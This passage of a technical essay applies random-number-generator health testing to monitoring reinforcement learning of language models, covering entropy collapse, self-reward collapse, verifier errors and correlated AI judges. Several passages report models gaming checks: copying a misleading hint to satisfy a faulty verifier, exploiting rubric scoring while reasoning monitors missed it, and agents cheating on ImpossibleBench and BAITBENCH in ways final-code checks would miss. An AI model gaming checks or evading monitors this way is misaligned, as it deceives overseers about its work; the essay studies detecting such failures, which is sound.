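A safeguard in the training method can make this worse. In GRPO, an update typically gains nothing more from changing a token's probability once the change exceeds about 20% of the previous value. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before reaching this limit, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Raising the upper limit therefore helps rare but successful choices and can keep entropy from collapsing. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a slower cause, in which random errors accumulate over many updates and degrade the distribution the model is learning to match. Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributes.

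Low entropy can also reduce the external signal that reaches the model, even if the verifier works perfectly. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. If the chance is 99% or 1%, only about 8% do. This is harmless on problems the model has mastered, but on problems it consistently gets wrong, there are no correct attempts for the verifier to reward.

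### When lower entropy is a success

A noise source is always worse when its entropy falls, but a model that has learned the answer to a question should become less uncertain about it. In the earlier example of sharpening, a model's preference for answer A over answer B grew from 60–40 to 88–12, and its entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.52 bits. The drop would be the same whether A was right or wrong, so an entropy test alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

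In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in many ways. The table shows some of their results on five mathematics benchmarks. "Average accuracy" is the share of all attempts that were correct. "Solved at least once" is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

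| Training method | Policy entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Bonus for uncertain tokens | 0.02 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Limits on the updates that most reduce entropy | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive control with the initial entropy as its target | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper limit on probability increases | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
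| Learning only from unsuccessful attempts | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Zhang's halving rule would have set the alarm threshold for these runs at an entropy of about 0.18. Under plain GRPO, entropy fell far below that while the model's accuracy more than doubled. Across the trained models, entropy varied about 50-fold, but average accuracy varied by no more than three percentage points.

The methods that preserved more entropy solved a wider range of problems at least once, although even plain GRPO solved more than the original model. Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A model's confidence may therefore become less useful for checking its answers as its entropy falls.

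The relationship between entropy and performance also depended on the task. On a programming benchmark, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. On an instruction-following test, the correlation was +0.63. On the mathematics benchmarks, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42.

The formula from Cui and colleagues describes only training in which nothing preserves entropy, but a model can improve without losing entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on one mathematics competition, AIME 2024, kept rising and ended above that of plain GRPO.

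In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raised both accuracy and entropy before reinforcement learning began. They trained models on correct solutions that the models were unlikely to produce. In one version, they also reduced the probability of confident mistakes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on the unlikely solutions alone raised a small model's average accuracy from 20.2% to 26.2%.

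A developer needs a second measurement to interpret a fall in entropy. If accuracy on fresh, independently checked problems rises as entropy falls, the model is probably learning. If accuracy has stopped rising while the model still fails many problems, it may have stopped exploring too soon. Counting how many problems it solves at least once in many attempts would help show whether it has lost useful alternative approaches.

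### When entropy rises too far

NIST's tests need to detect only a loss of entropy, since extra unpredictability never harms a noise source. A model, however, can become too unpredictable, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call entropy explosion in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They trained an eight-billion-weight model with the higher limit on probability increases that researchers use to prevent collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and unstable, and the model's scores stopped improving.

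Higher entropy did not lead to more useful exploration. The model's most uncertain tokens included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" early in training, but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Most of the rise in entropy came from unsuccessful attempts, which fits the high entropy that Jin and colleagues found when they trained only on failures.

Wu and colleagues changed which attempts affect the model. With one setting, the model learns only from successes when up to 60% of its attempts at a problem succeed, and only from failures when more than 60% do. About 80% of attempts then have no effect on training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the first rule minimizes the change in entropy in a single update, which guards against explosion, and the second maximizes it, which guards against collapse. In their experiments, entropy stayed stable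 and scores kept improving.

Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents to do simulated household tasks and shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first because the agents were learning the correct format for their commands, so an alarm at this stage would have been false. Later it rose sharply, fell and rose again. During the rises, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose product features that did not appear on the page.

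Li and colleagues trace the rises to similarities between successful and unsuccessful attempts. When the model represents the two almost identically, training that makes a failure less likely also makes successes less likely, and probability spreads to other outputs. The attempts then become more varied, this interference weakens, and entropy falls until the attempts become similar again. Adding a training objective that separated the representations of successes and failures raised one model's success rate from 0% to 79.69%.

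The repeated sentences and invented features could persist after entropy came back down, so a normal entropy reading after an alarm does not prove that the model has recovered.

An entropy test for reinforcement learning would need both a lower and an upper limit. OpenTitan's Markov test, which raises an alarm if neighbouring bits differ too often or too rarely, is a closer model than NIST's two approved tests. The right limits would depend on the task and the stage of training. For example, a range that suited an agent after it had learned its command format would be wrong for its first few training steps.

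### Controlling entropy and monitoring it

Many developers now try to control entropy as well as measure it. According to verl's *Recipe*, the two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy raised a 32-billion-weight model's average score from 45.8 to 50.3 with one method and 52.2 with the other. *STARE* (2026) describes a method that adjusts training whenever entropy moves away from a target. The method kept training stable for thousands of steps on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and beat competing methods by 4% to 8% on two mathematics competitions.

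When a controller keeps entropy near its target, entropy becomes less useful as a warning, just as a room's temperature reveals little about a broken window while the heating can compensate. A developer could instead monitor how strongly the controller is correcting entropy. In the adaptive method that Jin and colleagues used, a coefficient increases after every step in which entropy is below its target and decreases otherwise. A coefficient that kept climbing might reveal a growing problem while entropy looked normal. This is an inference from how the controller works, and it would need testing.

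### Averages that hide lost choices

Average entropy can miss a change that affects only a few important tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is consistently higher at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". Entropy is low at most other tokens.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. The model has two bits of entropy at each of 50 turning points and 0.1 bits at each of the other 950 tokens, an average of 0.195 bits. If the turning points lose three-quarters of their entropy and the other tokens do not change, the average falls to 0.12 bits, which is still 62% of its original value. The halving rule would not raise an alarm, even though the model had lost most of the variation in its lines of reasoning.

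*Reasoning with Exploration* proposes rewarding uncertain tokens more strongly to encourage exploration. But Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up the collapse of entropy, because updates to uncertain tokens change it the most. In Jin and colleagues' results, a bonus of this kind left entropy as low as plain GRPO did.

Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics reduced entropy more on mathematical prompts than on others. A fixed set of general prompts, like Zhang's anchors, could therefore be slow to show a loss of diversity in one subject.

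### Measuring the spread of whole answers

Another approach compares complete answers. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program, called an encoder, to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers are the answer's coordinates in a 384-dimensional space, where answers with similar meanings lie close together.

They put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix M and calculate the Gram matrix, G = MMᵀ. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ₃₈₄, show how far the answers extend in each of 384 separate directions. The measure of diversity is

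log det G = Σ log λⱼ

If there are only two directions and both eigenvalues are 100, the sum of their natural logarithms is 9.2. If the second eigenvalue falls to 1, the sum drops to 4.6, and if it falls to 0.01, the sum drops to zero. The measure therefore falls sharply when answers stop varying in one direction, even if they still vary in another. The logarithm of a zero eigenvalue would be infinitely negative, so Gu and colleagues add a small constant to each eigenvalue.

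They tested the measure on OPT-125M, a small language model, in a loop with no real data after the start. In each generation, the model wrote continuations of 1,000 passages from technical documents and then trained on them. Training restarted from the original model every time in one version and continued from the previous generation's weights in the other. The prompts, sampling settings and evaluation encoder stayed the same throughout.

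After 50 generations, the measure had fallen by 151 in the first version and by 1,537 in the second. Spread evenly over the 384 directions, these drops mean a typical eigenvalue shrank to about two-thirds of its original size in the first version and to about one fifty-fifth in the second. When the weights carried over, the measure also fell well before repeated phrases became common in the text.

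Gu and colleagues also calculated a more cautious version from the same sample of answers, which assumes that answers outside the sample could extend strongly in every direction. This version fell by 142 when training restarted each time but by only 2.4 when the weights carried over, so it barely detected the more severe contraction. Hill found a similar problem in NIST's health tests, which are less sensitive because they make a cautious assumption about the source. Gu and colleagues treat a large gap between the two versions as itself a warning sign.

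SIGMA needs only a model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the weights. The auditor would still need an alarm threshold, because SIGMA fell steadily even in the loop that restarted every time. SIGMA also shares entropy's main weakness, since answers can converge because they are all correct. It could also miss a model that drifts away from the truth while its answers stay varied.

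## Failures that leave the outputs looking normal

Measuring the entropy and diversity of a model's outputs cannot show whether any external signal shaped those outputs. Cryptographic engineers face the same limit with random number generators, so NIST's health tests normally examine raw samples from the noise source, before conditioning. The nearest equivalent in AI training would be to test the data and verdicts that enter the loop.

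### A predictable generator with good statistics

Suppose an engineer encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... with AES, using an all-zero key, and releases the results as random numbers. Anyone who knows the design can compute every bit, so the output has no entropy. It would still pass the usual statistical tests. Such a test calculates the probability that a perfect generator would produce a result at least as unusual, and fails the sequence if that probability is below, say, 1%. The zero-key generator would fail about one sequence in a hundred, just as a perfect generator would. A test could detect the flaw only by checking for that particular key.

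NIST's best-known collection of output tests, SP 800-22, contains 15 tests. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) says the collection measures how bad a generator is, not how good. A failure is evidence of a fault, but a poor generator may still pass. *On the Design of LIL Tests for (Pseudo) Random Generators* (2014) makes the same criticism. McKay states that SP 800-22 does not apply to entropy sources and that NIST is revising it. Saarinen went further, calling such tests "clearly obsolete, possibly harmful" in the title of a 2022 paper. A pass can be harmful if a designer takes it as proof of security.

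NIST's health tests can miss a predictable source if its statistics are good. Nieto Morales, Bishwas and Varghese (2025), in *Quantum-enabled framework for the Advanced Encryption Standard in the post-quantum era*, simulated eight faults and applied the Repetition Count and Adaptive Proportion Tests. The tests detected seven, including constant output, bias and a periodic pattern. They missed the eighth, a simple formula that computed each number from the last while keeping all values equally common. Testing raw samples works because a failing circuit usually leaves visible flaws in them, so it does not help if an algorithm has replaced the circuit.

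Nieto Morales and colleagues could not test raw samples from their commercial quantum generator because its USB connection supplies only the output of an internal deterministic generator. Their estimate of 7.99 bits of min-entropy per byte therefore applies to the deterministic generator's output, not to the quantum process behind it. A customer who can query a finished AI model but cannot see its training data is in a similar position.

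To rely on a model's outputs, a developer would have to show that losing external signal always changes those outputs in a recognisable way. This would meet the condition that Kelsey sets for tests after conditioning.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Self-rewarded reinforcement learning is a good test case because developers can remove all external verdicts and compare the result with ordinary training. Majority voting, described earlier, rewards each attempt that matches the model's most common answer.

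Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) trained a seven-billion-weight mathematics model this way on three sets of problems. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each. At its peak, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems, whichever set it trained on. For two of the sets, that peak matched the peak from training with the true answers.

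The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agree.

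The broader study by He and colleagues compared five self-rewards on a smaller model, also using DAPO. The majority-vote reward kept rising after both test accuracy and the accuracy of the rewards had started to fall. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Other self-rewards failed in different ways. One used the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which taught it to write answers that were too short. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token answer only 0.003%. Two rewards for low entropy led to repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that four rewards for confidence in programming also helped early on but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later.

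Success also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen models with extra mathematical training. Rewarding confident token predictions led to collapse in every setting.

The table compares the signals that a developer could have watched in the majority-vote experiments.

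| Signal | Requires true answers? | Behaviour around the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reward | No | Jumped suddenly in Shafayat and colleagues' run; kept rising in He and colleagues' |
| Distance from the starting model's token probabilities | No | Jumped as accuracy began to fall in Shafayat and colleagues' run |
| Policy entropy | No | Fell faster than in training with true answers in He and colleagues' run; Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote high-entropy text |
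| Accuracy of the rewards | Yes | Fell along with test accuracy in He and colleagues' run |
| Accuracy on a small set of labelled problems | Yes | Peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests in Shafayat and colleagues' run |

Signals that can be computed without correct answers are hard to interpret. Self-reward also rises when a model learns, because a model that solves more problems agrees with itself more often. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, the model came to agree with itself almost completely without collapsing. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps. With 512 problems, training always collapsed, but the divergence was only about twice as large. An alarm threshold would have to fall within that gap, and the gap could differ for another model.

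A small labelled set was more useful. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used them to find a stopping point that was close to the best for every other test. With one attempt per problem and accuracy near 50%, the standard error on a set this size is about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

He and colleagues also propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of self-rewards are accurate. Across seven models, collapse took between 14 and 195 steps with their fastest settings, and the models that lasted longer gained more from training with true answers. The method requires true answers, because measuring a reward's accuracy means comparing it with the true reward, although they describe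 it as needing none.

### Better scores from wrong rewards

A model's scores on an independent test can rise even when its training rewards are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong. It improved on two mathematics competitions, even though none of the majority answers were correct after 100 steps. In another experiment, they trained the model on single problems and mostly rewarded wrong answers, and it learned to solve two problems outside the training set.

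In 2025, Shao and colleagues (cited by Rahman and colleagues) found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as true ones. The effect depended on the model family, and Wilson, Huang and Huang note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that Qwen models are known to benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness. One likely reason is that training brings out skills the model already has. In some cases, the model may also have seen the test problems before.

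Rahman and colleagues trained models after replacing some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models did worse once the share reached 50%. On mathematics, though, the Llama model's training reward followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong answers, so a developer watching only that curve could not have distinguished a correct answer key from a mostly wrong one.

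When the models trained on eight mathematics problems, the Llama model's answers were more varied than Qwen's, but it improved less on new problems, so diversity did not reveal the problem. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to assess whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, and this showed the clearest difference. Llama often reached the right answer through steps that did not justify it, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

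These results suggest a control like the placebo in a drug trial. A developer could repeat part of the training with random rewards. If scores rose as much as before, the verifier's verdicts probably did not cause the improvement. This comparison would take extra computing power, but it would directly test how much the verdicts contribute.

### What the training record cannot reveal

A verifier can also steadily supply external verdicts that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no one can detect this from the training record alone, even if it includes every response, reward, probability and gradient.

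The proof compares two situations with the same model and verifier. In the first, every accepted response is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. The verifier accepts the same responses in both, so the rewards and updates are the same and the records are statistically identical. Any alarm based on those records is useless because it goes off equally often in both situations, which means its power equals its false alarm rate. Statistical tests miss the zero-key generator for much the same reason, because the data they examine do not contain the relevant fact.

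The result applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. A person who spots a mistake in an accepted answer adds information, and so does a second program with better tests.

Moya and colleagues tested a small language model on a task in which it had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then

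correct responses = p(1 − q)

Training rewards an increase in p regardless of q. After 20 rounds, p was 99.4%, but only 2.2% of responses were correct, so q was about 98%. The process can reinforce itself because wrong answers have more influence on the next update as they make up more of the rewarded responses.

Moya and colleagues then audited accepted responses against the full rules. They used the results to make wrong answers less likely, but removed any part of the correction that would directly slow the growth in acceptance. At the end of training, 97.2% of responses were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% were correct when only a quarter were. Real audits may work less well, because the task here was simple and the audits always gave the right verdict.

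Detecting a problem takes far fewer audits than correcting it. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95).

Reading the model's reasoning is another, less dependable way to look for false successes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training in which a judge scores answers against a list of criteria. Monitors that checked the model's reasoning with a fixed procedure raised no alarm in three of six runs where the model had learned to exploit the scoring. Access to the score did not make them more accurate in the other three.

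### Accounting for external signal

A developer could track how much of each training update depends on external verdicts. The scheme below is a proposal, not an established practice.

Counting verdicts is the simplest way to measure the external share, but it can mislead. Suppose a proof checker judges 64 of the 256 problems in a batch and majority voting judges the rest. By count, the external share is 25%. But if every attempt fails on 50 of the 64 checked problems, the model learns nothing from those 50, as explained earlier for GRPO. If it learns from all the other problems, only 14 of those 206, or about 7%, have an external verdict.

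A better account would measure the updates themselves. An update is a list of changes to the model's weights, and it is the sum of a part due to external verdicts, G_ext, and a part due to self-reward, G_self. With G as the total, the external share could be defined as

external share = (G_ext · G) / (G · G)

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. The external and self-rewarded shares then add up to 1. A negative external share would mean that self-reward was pushing the model in the opposite direction from the verifier, and more strongly.

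Wilson and colleagues show that this kind of calculation is feasible. They stored a compressed record of how each attempt would change the weights, and could then work out the update that any reward would have produced from the same attempts. They used this to compare majority voting with true answers:

G_majority = (1 − β) G_true + E

Here β is the fraction of the correct update that majority voting fails to deliver, and E is the part of the majority-voting update that points in an unrelated direction. After 20 training steps, β was 2% and E was 24% as long as the correct update, so the two updates were only 14 degrees apart.

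The match is close because the model learns from many problems at once. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own reward causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other problems cause the rest. A wrong reward therefore does little harm unless many other rewards push the model in the same wrong direction.

Suppose a batch has 10,000 problems, each pushing the model one unit in the right direction, and 2,000 of them also push it one unit sideways because their rewards are wrong. If the sideways pushes point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about 45 units, the square root of 2,000. If they all point the same way, they add up to 2,000 units.

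The table shows what happened when Wilson and colleagues introduced different errors. The last column estimates how well each update would agree, in a very large batch, with an update based on true answers. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Agreement with true answers |
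|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

To create the length-dependent errors, they reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. An audit that only counted errors would have given the second and third rows the same result, although one update was sound and the other was mostly misdirected. Auditors therefore need to record both how many verdicts are wrong and what the wrong ones have in common.

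Close agreement at each step does not make self-reward safe for long runs. On a set of mathematics problems, the most common of 64 answers was correct 74.7% of the time before training. At step 20, it was correct 77.2% of the time after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training with true answers. Errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than they would have in random directions. The training runs were far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall. If a model collapsed into giving one answer to every problem, it would have an extreme form of shared error, so agreement would probably drop before or during the collapse. Nobody appears to have tested a drop in agreement as an alarm.

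The measurement requires true answers for at least a sample of problems, and Wilson and colleagues used between 151 and 636 problems per model. It can also fail, as it did at step 10, when even two updates based on true answers agreed poorly and the estimate was too unstable to report. An alarm based on this measurement would need a rule for periods without a reliable reading.

### Known-answer tests for the verifier

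Kelsey notes that the known-answer tests devices run on their deterministic generators are useless for noise sources. In a training loop, such tests can similarly check the grader but not the supply of new data. A developer can submit a proof with a known error and confirm that the proof checker rejects it, but new web pages and user ratings have no known correct version.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how readily it exploits a faulty check. Because the benchmark's designers planted the contradictions, the pass rate does not show whether a developer's own test suite has faults. To find those, the developer would have to submit known wrong solutions to that suite.

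*BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a classification task in which the data offer no honest way to predict the labels. A model can still get a good score by luck if it tries enough programs and keeps the best. With 200 test examples and two equally likely labels, guessing gives a score of 50% on average, but the best of 100 independent guessers would typically reach about 59%. Two AI judges agreed that 41 runs on this task involved cheating, and in all 41 the evidence was in the steps the agent had taken, not in the code it submitted. Across all the tasks, runs with cheating tended to contain more experiments that the agent had marked as worth keeping. A check on the final program alone would have missed the cheating in those 41 runs, just as a test after conditioning misses a weak noise source.

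Known-answer tests are less likely to catch faults in verifiers than in ciphers. An error in an AES program usually corrupts almost every output, so a few test cases will find it. A verifier can be right about nearly everything and still be wrong about the one kind of answer that a model learns to produce. The verifier that checked only two digits would reject 99% of random wrong answers, so it would have a 60% chance of rejecting all 50 in a test set. A single copy of the misleading hint would have exposed the fault. Developers would therefore need to keep adding test cases based on what the model does, including answers that auditors have found to be wrong.

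The test cases also have to stay out of training. If an impossible task entered the training set by mistake, the model would earn a reward for cheating on it. The YubiKey fault described earlier began in a similar way, when data from a self-test remained in the buffer that supplied random values.

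## Whether the outside source is independent

A developer who counts human text, web pages and several AI judges as outside inputs to a training loop overestimates the external signal if the judges make the same mistakes or models wrote many of the web pages. Each input might still pass its own tests. Designers of random number generators likewise overestimate entropy when they add up the entropy of noise sources that depend on one another.

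### How NIST credits entropy

Suppose sources A and B each produce a number from 0 to 15, with all 16 values equally likely, so each output has four bits of min-entropy. If the sources are independent, a pair of outputs has 256 equally likely values, or eight bits. If B always repeats A, only 16 pairs can occur, and each pair has four bits. A designer who still counted eight bits per pair would stop after 48 pairs when collecting 384 bits for a seed, but would have only 192. Testing each source separately would not reveal the repetition, because each is good on its own.

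Partial copying loses almost as much min-entropy. If B repeats A half the time and is otherwise independent, each matching pair has a probability of 1/16 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16), or about 1 in 30. The pair has 4.9 bits of min-entropy, so B adds less than one bit to A's four.

Some designs combine sources with XOR, an operation that gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. If one source repeats the other, the result is always 0 and has no entropy. Kelsey and Celi, in *Physical Hardware Entropy Sources*, warn designers about this kind of cancellation. XOR can also hide a failure. According to *Care and Feeding of SP800-90B*, the XORed output of a few oscillators with no jitter, and therefore no entropy, passes most statistical tests.

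SP 800-90B treats multiple copies of one physical source as a single source, such as eight ring oscillators that each supply one bit of an eight-bit output. A designer may also feed other kinds of noise into the conditioning step, but NIST credits only the primary source because the entropy of the others is hard to estimate when the sources depend on one another. Network packets and hard drive accesses, for instance, may both follow the same burst of activity. In a draft of the standard, NIST (2016) asked readers how to assess dependent sources, but the final version does not attempt this.

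SP 800-90C deals with complete entropy sources that have already passed validation, and it does allow designers to add their entropy if the sources are independent. Barker and colleagues give two ways to count:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy that counts | Physical sources only | Physical and non-physical sources |
| Credit for 100 physical bits and 40 non-physical bits | 100 bits | 140 bits |
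| Does this meet a request for 128 bits? | No, the generator needs 28 more physical bits | Yes |

Under Method 1, the generator still uses the non-physical output, which may make it more secure, but doesn't rely on it.

Barker and colleagues assume that two sources are independent if their security boundaries do not overlap, such as when they are in separate cryptographic modules. This assumption comes from the design, not from measurements. It could be wrong if two separate modules shared an unstable power supply.

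Developers of training loops could adopt the stricter rule in SP 800-90B. They would use any data that seem helpful but count as external only data whose independence they can justify. This rule would be difficult to apply to web text, for example.

### Web pages that models wrote

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using snapshots going back to January 2019. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5% on the least central sites, which have the fewest important links pointing to them, and 11.6% on the most central.

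These figures come from detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. The simplest correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation, with error rates that varied by language, length and type of site. They estimated the false alarm rates largely from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, and the detection rates from texts of known origin.

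They ran two detectors, Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English pages. They also considered a commercial detector, Pangram 4, but its errors were too similar to Open Pangram's for it to count as an independent reading. NIST makes much the same judgement about copies of a noise source.

The corrected estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central the sites were. Language models had written almost nothing on the web by then, so the method may still be off by a few percentage points for some sites.

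In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure. The detector they used, Open Pangram, found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for its errors, and they may have counted fewer lightly edited pages. The English-only sample does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

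In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10% to 15% of pages include a publication date, and Pew cautions that these dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would not measure external signal, because it tests only a text's style, not whether the content depends on the model. For example, a town council might use a chatbot to turn its own flood records into a public notice, which would contain new facts in a model's words. A person might also write an article by hand that repeats a chatbot's mistake.

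### What SynthSentry can detect

A developer deciding whether to train on a collection of text needs an estimate for that collection, not for the web as a whole. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that does not require knowing which model might have written the text. It combines how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. AI text tends to have fewer rare phrases and to cause less disagreement among the models.

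The score is the collection's distance from ordinary human text:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements and μ their averages in human text. The matrix Σ describes how much the measurements vary, separately and together, in human text. The formula in effect divides by Σ, so two overlapping measurements don't count as separate evidence.

A randomly chosen AI document scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one in 82% to 96% of comparisons. None of the scoring models came from the same family as the model that wrote the text. Each test used only 12 AI and 12 human documents, so these percentages are very uncertain.

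When Myakala and colleagues set the alarm threshold using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the alarm wrongly flagged 21% of human legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples instead of the intended 5%. When they used 100 separate documents, the false alarm rate was between 4% and 7% in every subject. Most of these samples came from templates, so real documents might give different results.

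On crude, repetitive text, vocabulary alone tracked the share of synthetic material slightly better than the combined score did. In one experiment, discarding the most suspicious 75% of a collection also removed two or three of the eight documents that contained the facts the model was supposed to learn.

Myakala and colleagues did not test the score on text from models trained on earlier models' output, so they have not shown that it can detect a self-training loop. A writer who knew the score's three measurements could also evade it by keeping them all normal. The score also requires a sample of text known to predate widespread AI writing. Visokay and colleagues' correction relies on old pages too, so both methods depend on records of publication dates.

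### AI judges that share mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, hoping that a different company's model will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

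Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common could give the same one. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that gives the same wrong answer as the model it is checking won't catch the error.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

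Shared mistakes can distort a judge's scores. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own. The other model is right 70% of the time. Both are right on 65% of questions and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge approves 65% + 9% = 74% of the answers, four percentage points too many. If they gave the same wrong answer in only a third of those cases, the judge would approve exactly 70%, although some of its verdicts would still be wrong.

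The same judge can underrate a better model, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects. As a model in training becomes better than its judge, the judge may therefore start to penalise the model's improvements.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very good models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

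similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. In a comparison of nine judges with 39 other models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65.

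In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% correct and the small Qwen model got 41%.

Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had initially been less alike, which suggests that differences between models contribute to the value of outside supervision. However, much of this pattern reflected differences in accuracy, and the correlation between initial similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for them. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

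### Counting effective votes

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

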